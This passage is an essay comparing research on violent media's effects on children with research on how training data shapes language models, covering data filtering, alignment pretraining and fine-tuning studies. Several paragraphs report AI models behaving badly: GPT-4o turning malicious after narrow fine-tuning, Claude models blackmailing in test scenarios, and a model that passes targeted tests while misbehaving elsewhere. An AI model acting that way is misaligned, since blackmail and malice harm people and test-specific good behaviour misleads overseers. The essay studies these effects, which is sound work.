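A base model's output follows directly from the text it has learned to predict. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes calls this "the magical transmutation of observations into behavior". He argues that people's competent behaviour, by contrast, comes entirely from reinforcement learning, which is driven by rewards.

"Entirely" is a strong claim, given how readily children copied the attack on the Bobo doll. But Bandura's later experiment supports the distinction, because children could learn the attack without becoming inclined to copy it. Ordinary pretraining does not separate learning a behavior from becoming inclined to copy it, so a developer has to add something that does, such as the labels in conditional pretraining.

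If this difference matters, changing a base model's training text should affect its behaviour more than changing a person's entertainment does. Consistent with this, the strictest filters roughly halved toxic output, while violent games account for less than 1% of the variation in young people's aggression. But the two measures are not equivalent, because toxic output measures how often a model reproduces the kind of language it has read. The closest human equivalent would be how often viewers repeat lines from a film, whereas aggression towards other people goes beyond repetition.

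The difference also shrinks after pretraining. Some post-training methods reward a model for certain answers, which is closer to how Byrnes thinks people learn. In *Alignment Pretraining*, post-training removed most of the advantage that filtering had given the base model. Results from base models are therefore a poor guide to how closely a finished assistant will resemble its pretraining data.

### Models have no upbringing outside their text

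Children have already learned a great deal from family, friends and school by the time they see a violent film, whereas a base model starts with random numbers and learns only from its text. *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, an online essay, argues that training data and methods matter more than the underlying technology, so a sufficiently capable AI raised like a child might turn out much like a person. It concedes that today's large base models seem alien.

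In the comments on *Nature < Nurture for AIs*, one reader suggested that such an AI would also need human-like motives built in, which would undermine the conclusion. The essay's author agreed that built-in motives would undermine it, but was not assuming them. The reader then imagined replacing the child with a video camera and training a model to predict the recording. The model would receive the sights and sounds of a childhood but, as in pretraining, nobody would respond to anything it did.

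Removing depictions of harm therefore takes more away from a model than from a child. A child who stops watching violent television still sees playground fights, hears the news and gets told off for hitting. A model whose developers delete violent text can learn about violence only from what the filter missed. So filtering could plausibly make a model worse at recognising harm, as Longpre and colleagues found, while nobody expects a child who watches gentler cartoons to have trouble recognising a punch.

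A model that has already been through pretraining and post-training is more like a viewer, because it has a history before it encounters the new material. That history gave less protection than one might expect. Xing and colleagues changed their models with a tiny fraction of the text the models had already been trained on, and bad advice about cars was enough to make GPT-4o malicious. However, these models trained on nothing but the new text for a while, whereas no viewer watches one kind of programme and does nothing else.

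### Researchers can choose everything a model reads

Researchers can choose all the text a model is trained on, and can train two models on texts that differ in only one respect. Media researchers cannot control everything a child sees from birth.

Training experiments avoid a serious problem in surveys of young people. Drummond and colleagues discuss the "crud factor", the tendency of almost everything in a large survey to correlate slightly with everything else. They suggest that the case for restricting games to protect young people's mental health may be no stronger than the case for restricting potatoes or eyeglasses. In a training experiment, a model that is already aggressive can't seek out violent text.

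Experiments on models have far fewer subjects than studies of people. Drummond and colleagues combined data on about 21,000 young people, while most pretraining experiments use one or two training runs per condition. Testing each model on thousands of prompts doesn't make up for this, just as asking one child a thousand questions wouldn't show how children differ.

A team would need about 17 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one standard deviation between training runs. *Alignment Pretraining* reports a cost of $35,000 per run, so two conditions would cost about $1.2 million. Detecting a difference three times as large would take only about four runs per condition, so small samples are less of a problem when effects are large, as they were for the documents about well-behaved AI.

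Xing and colleagues treated their four models much as a psychologist would treat four participants, and counted average differences of more than 0.3 standard deviations as important. With two independent groups of four, chance would typically move such an estimate by about 0.7 standard deviations. Using the same four models in both conditions makes the comparison more precise, but four models is still a very small sample.

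Control over the training text also affects who is responsible for the result. Ars Technica's headline, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), recalls the old complaint that films corrupt their audiences. But Anthropic had more control over how its model developed than film-makers have over how their viewers are raised, because it chose both what the model read and how to train it afterwards.

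### Weaknesses that both fields share

Studies of viewers and models both measure something convenient in place of serious harm. Psychologists have measured how loud a noise people choose for an opponent. Xing and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about everyday situations to measure traits such as psychopathy. Llama's psychopathy score was 2 without any posts, 40 after the control posts and 76 after the junk posts. The control posts were long and unpopular, which seems unlikely to make a model much more psychopathic, so further training of almost any kind probably disturbed Llama's answers.

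A convenient measure can also improve while the underlying problem remains. Pupils who have taken a course on violent media may know which answers their teachers want. Kutasov and colleagues describe a similar problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After training on scenarios like those in the test, it hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations.

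Interventions in both fields tend to change several things at once. The school lessons in San Jose reduced all screen time, including non-violent programmes. When *Safety Pretraining* rewrote harmful pages, it changed their style as well as their attitude to harm.

Results can also depend on choices that readers may barely notice. According to Drummond and colleagues, the earlier meta-analysis by Prescott and colleagues found larger effects over longer periods with a method that assumes every study is estimating the same effect, but not with one that allows the true effect to vary. In the study by Xing and colleagues, the result of one safety test depended on the definition of junk. When GPT-4o-mini picked out superficial or sensational posts as junk, the risk score on harmful requests was 84 after both the junk and the control posts. With the other definition, the two scores differed by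 21 points. A second safety test showed a similar rise with either definition.

Researchers may also mistake short-term effects for lasting ones. Many experiments on games test players within minutes of playing. Models that refused almost every harmful request after post-training did so much less reliably after further training on mathematics. Xing and colleagues tried to reverse the damage they had caused, but after training on 50,000 examples of following instructions, a gap of 17 points remained on the test of harmful requests. However, they had not chosen those examples to teach refusal. *Alignment Pretraining* used more than two million conversations in its post-training, and retraining on that scale might remove the damage.

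Researchers studying violent games have had longer to discover such problems. Drummond and colleagues count perhaps 10 to 12 preregistered studies, most of which found no effect. They also note that average estimates have fallen from about 0.15 in early meta-analyses to 0.059 in their own, although the newer figures cover only long-term studies. The effects reported in research on training data may shrink in the same way. Documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect in the original experiment, but little consistent effect in OpenAI's more realistic tests. That is only one example, and preregistration is still rare in machine learning.

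### Removal, replacement and explanation

The table compares three approaches that researchers have tried with both people and models.

| Approach | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | Less aggression on two of four measures, in one trial with two schools | Less toxic output, slightly worse recognition of toxicity, and uncertain effects on refusal |
| Replacement | Slightly better behaviour in one trial, as rated by parents who took part in the programme | Far fewer harmful choices in multiple-choice tests, but little consistent change in OpenAI's realistic tests |
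| Explanation | Less aggression among pupils who were aggressive at the start; no significant effect after two years | Less misbehaviour in several experiments, few of which separated explanation from other changes |

The evidence about people is thin in every row of the table, and none of the trials isolated the effect of violent content. For both viewers and models, the effect of removing violent material depends on what replaces it. Young men who missed a violent film might have gone drinking instead, and developers who filter training data might add new, clean documents or repeat the ones that remain. But the same is true of removing almost anything, so this similarity reveals little about how violent material affects viewers or models.

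Replacement looks similar in the two columns mainly because both studies used good examples. The preschool trial swapped whole programmes for several months, while *Alignment Pretraining* added documents that closely matched its test questions. The same team also added kindly AI characters to old novels, which is a fairer comparison with the preschool trial but worked much less well.

The most interesting similarity between viewers and models is the role of explanation. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a temptation to misbehave, which lowered misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When they used responses that also tended to discuss the assistant's values, the rate fell to about 3%. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could adopt different values after identical fine-tuning, depending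 on which explanations of their intended behaviour they had been trained on beforehand. The German school course also used explanation, but combined it with cutting down on violent media.

Even this similarity is only suggestive. The German pupils seem to have become less aggressive because they came to find aggression less acceptable. Claude may have changed for a simpler reason. It was trained to write out the ethical reasoning, and an answer that begins by weighing right and wrong may be less likely to end in blackmail.

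Researchers could test the similarity more directly by using the same stories with children and models. Small children seem to miss the lesson at the end of an educational programme and copy the unkindness that came before it. A base model also learns to predict the unkind scenes before it reaches the lesson. Researchers could move the lesson to the beginning of each story, or leave it out, and measure whether this affects children and models in the same way.
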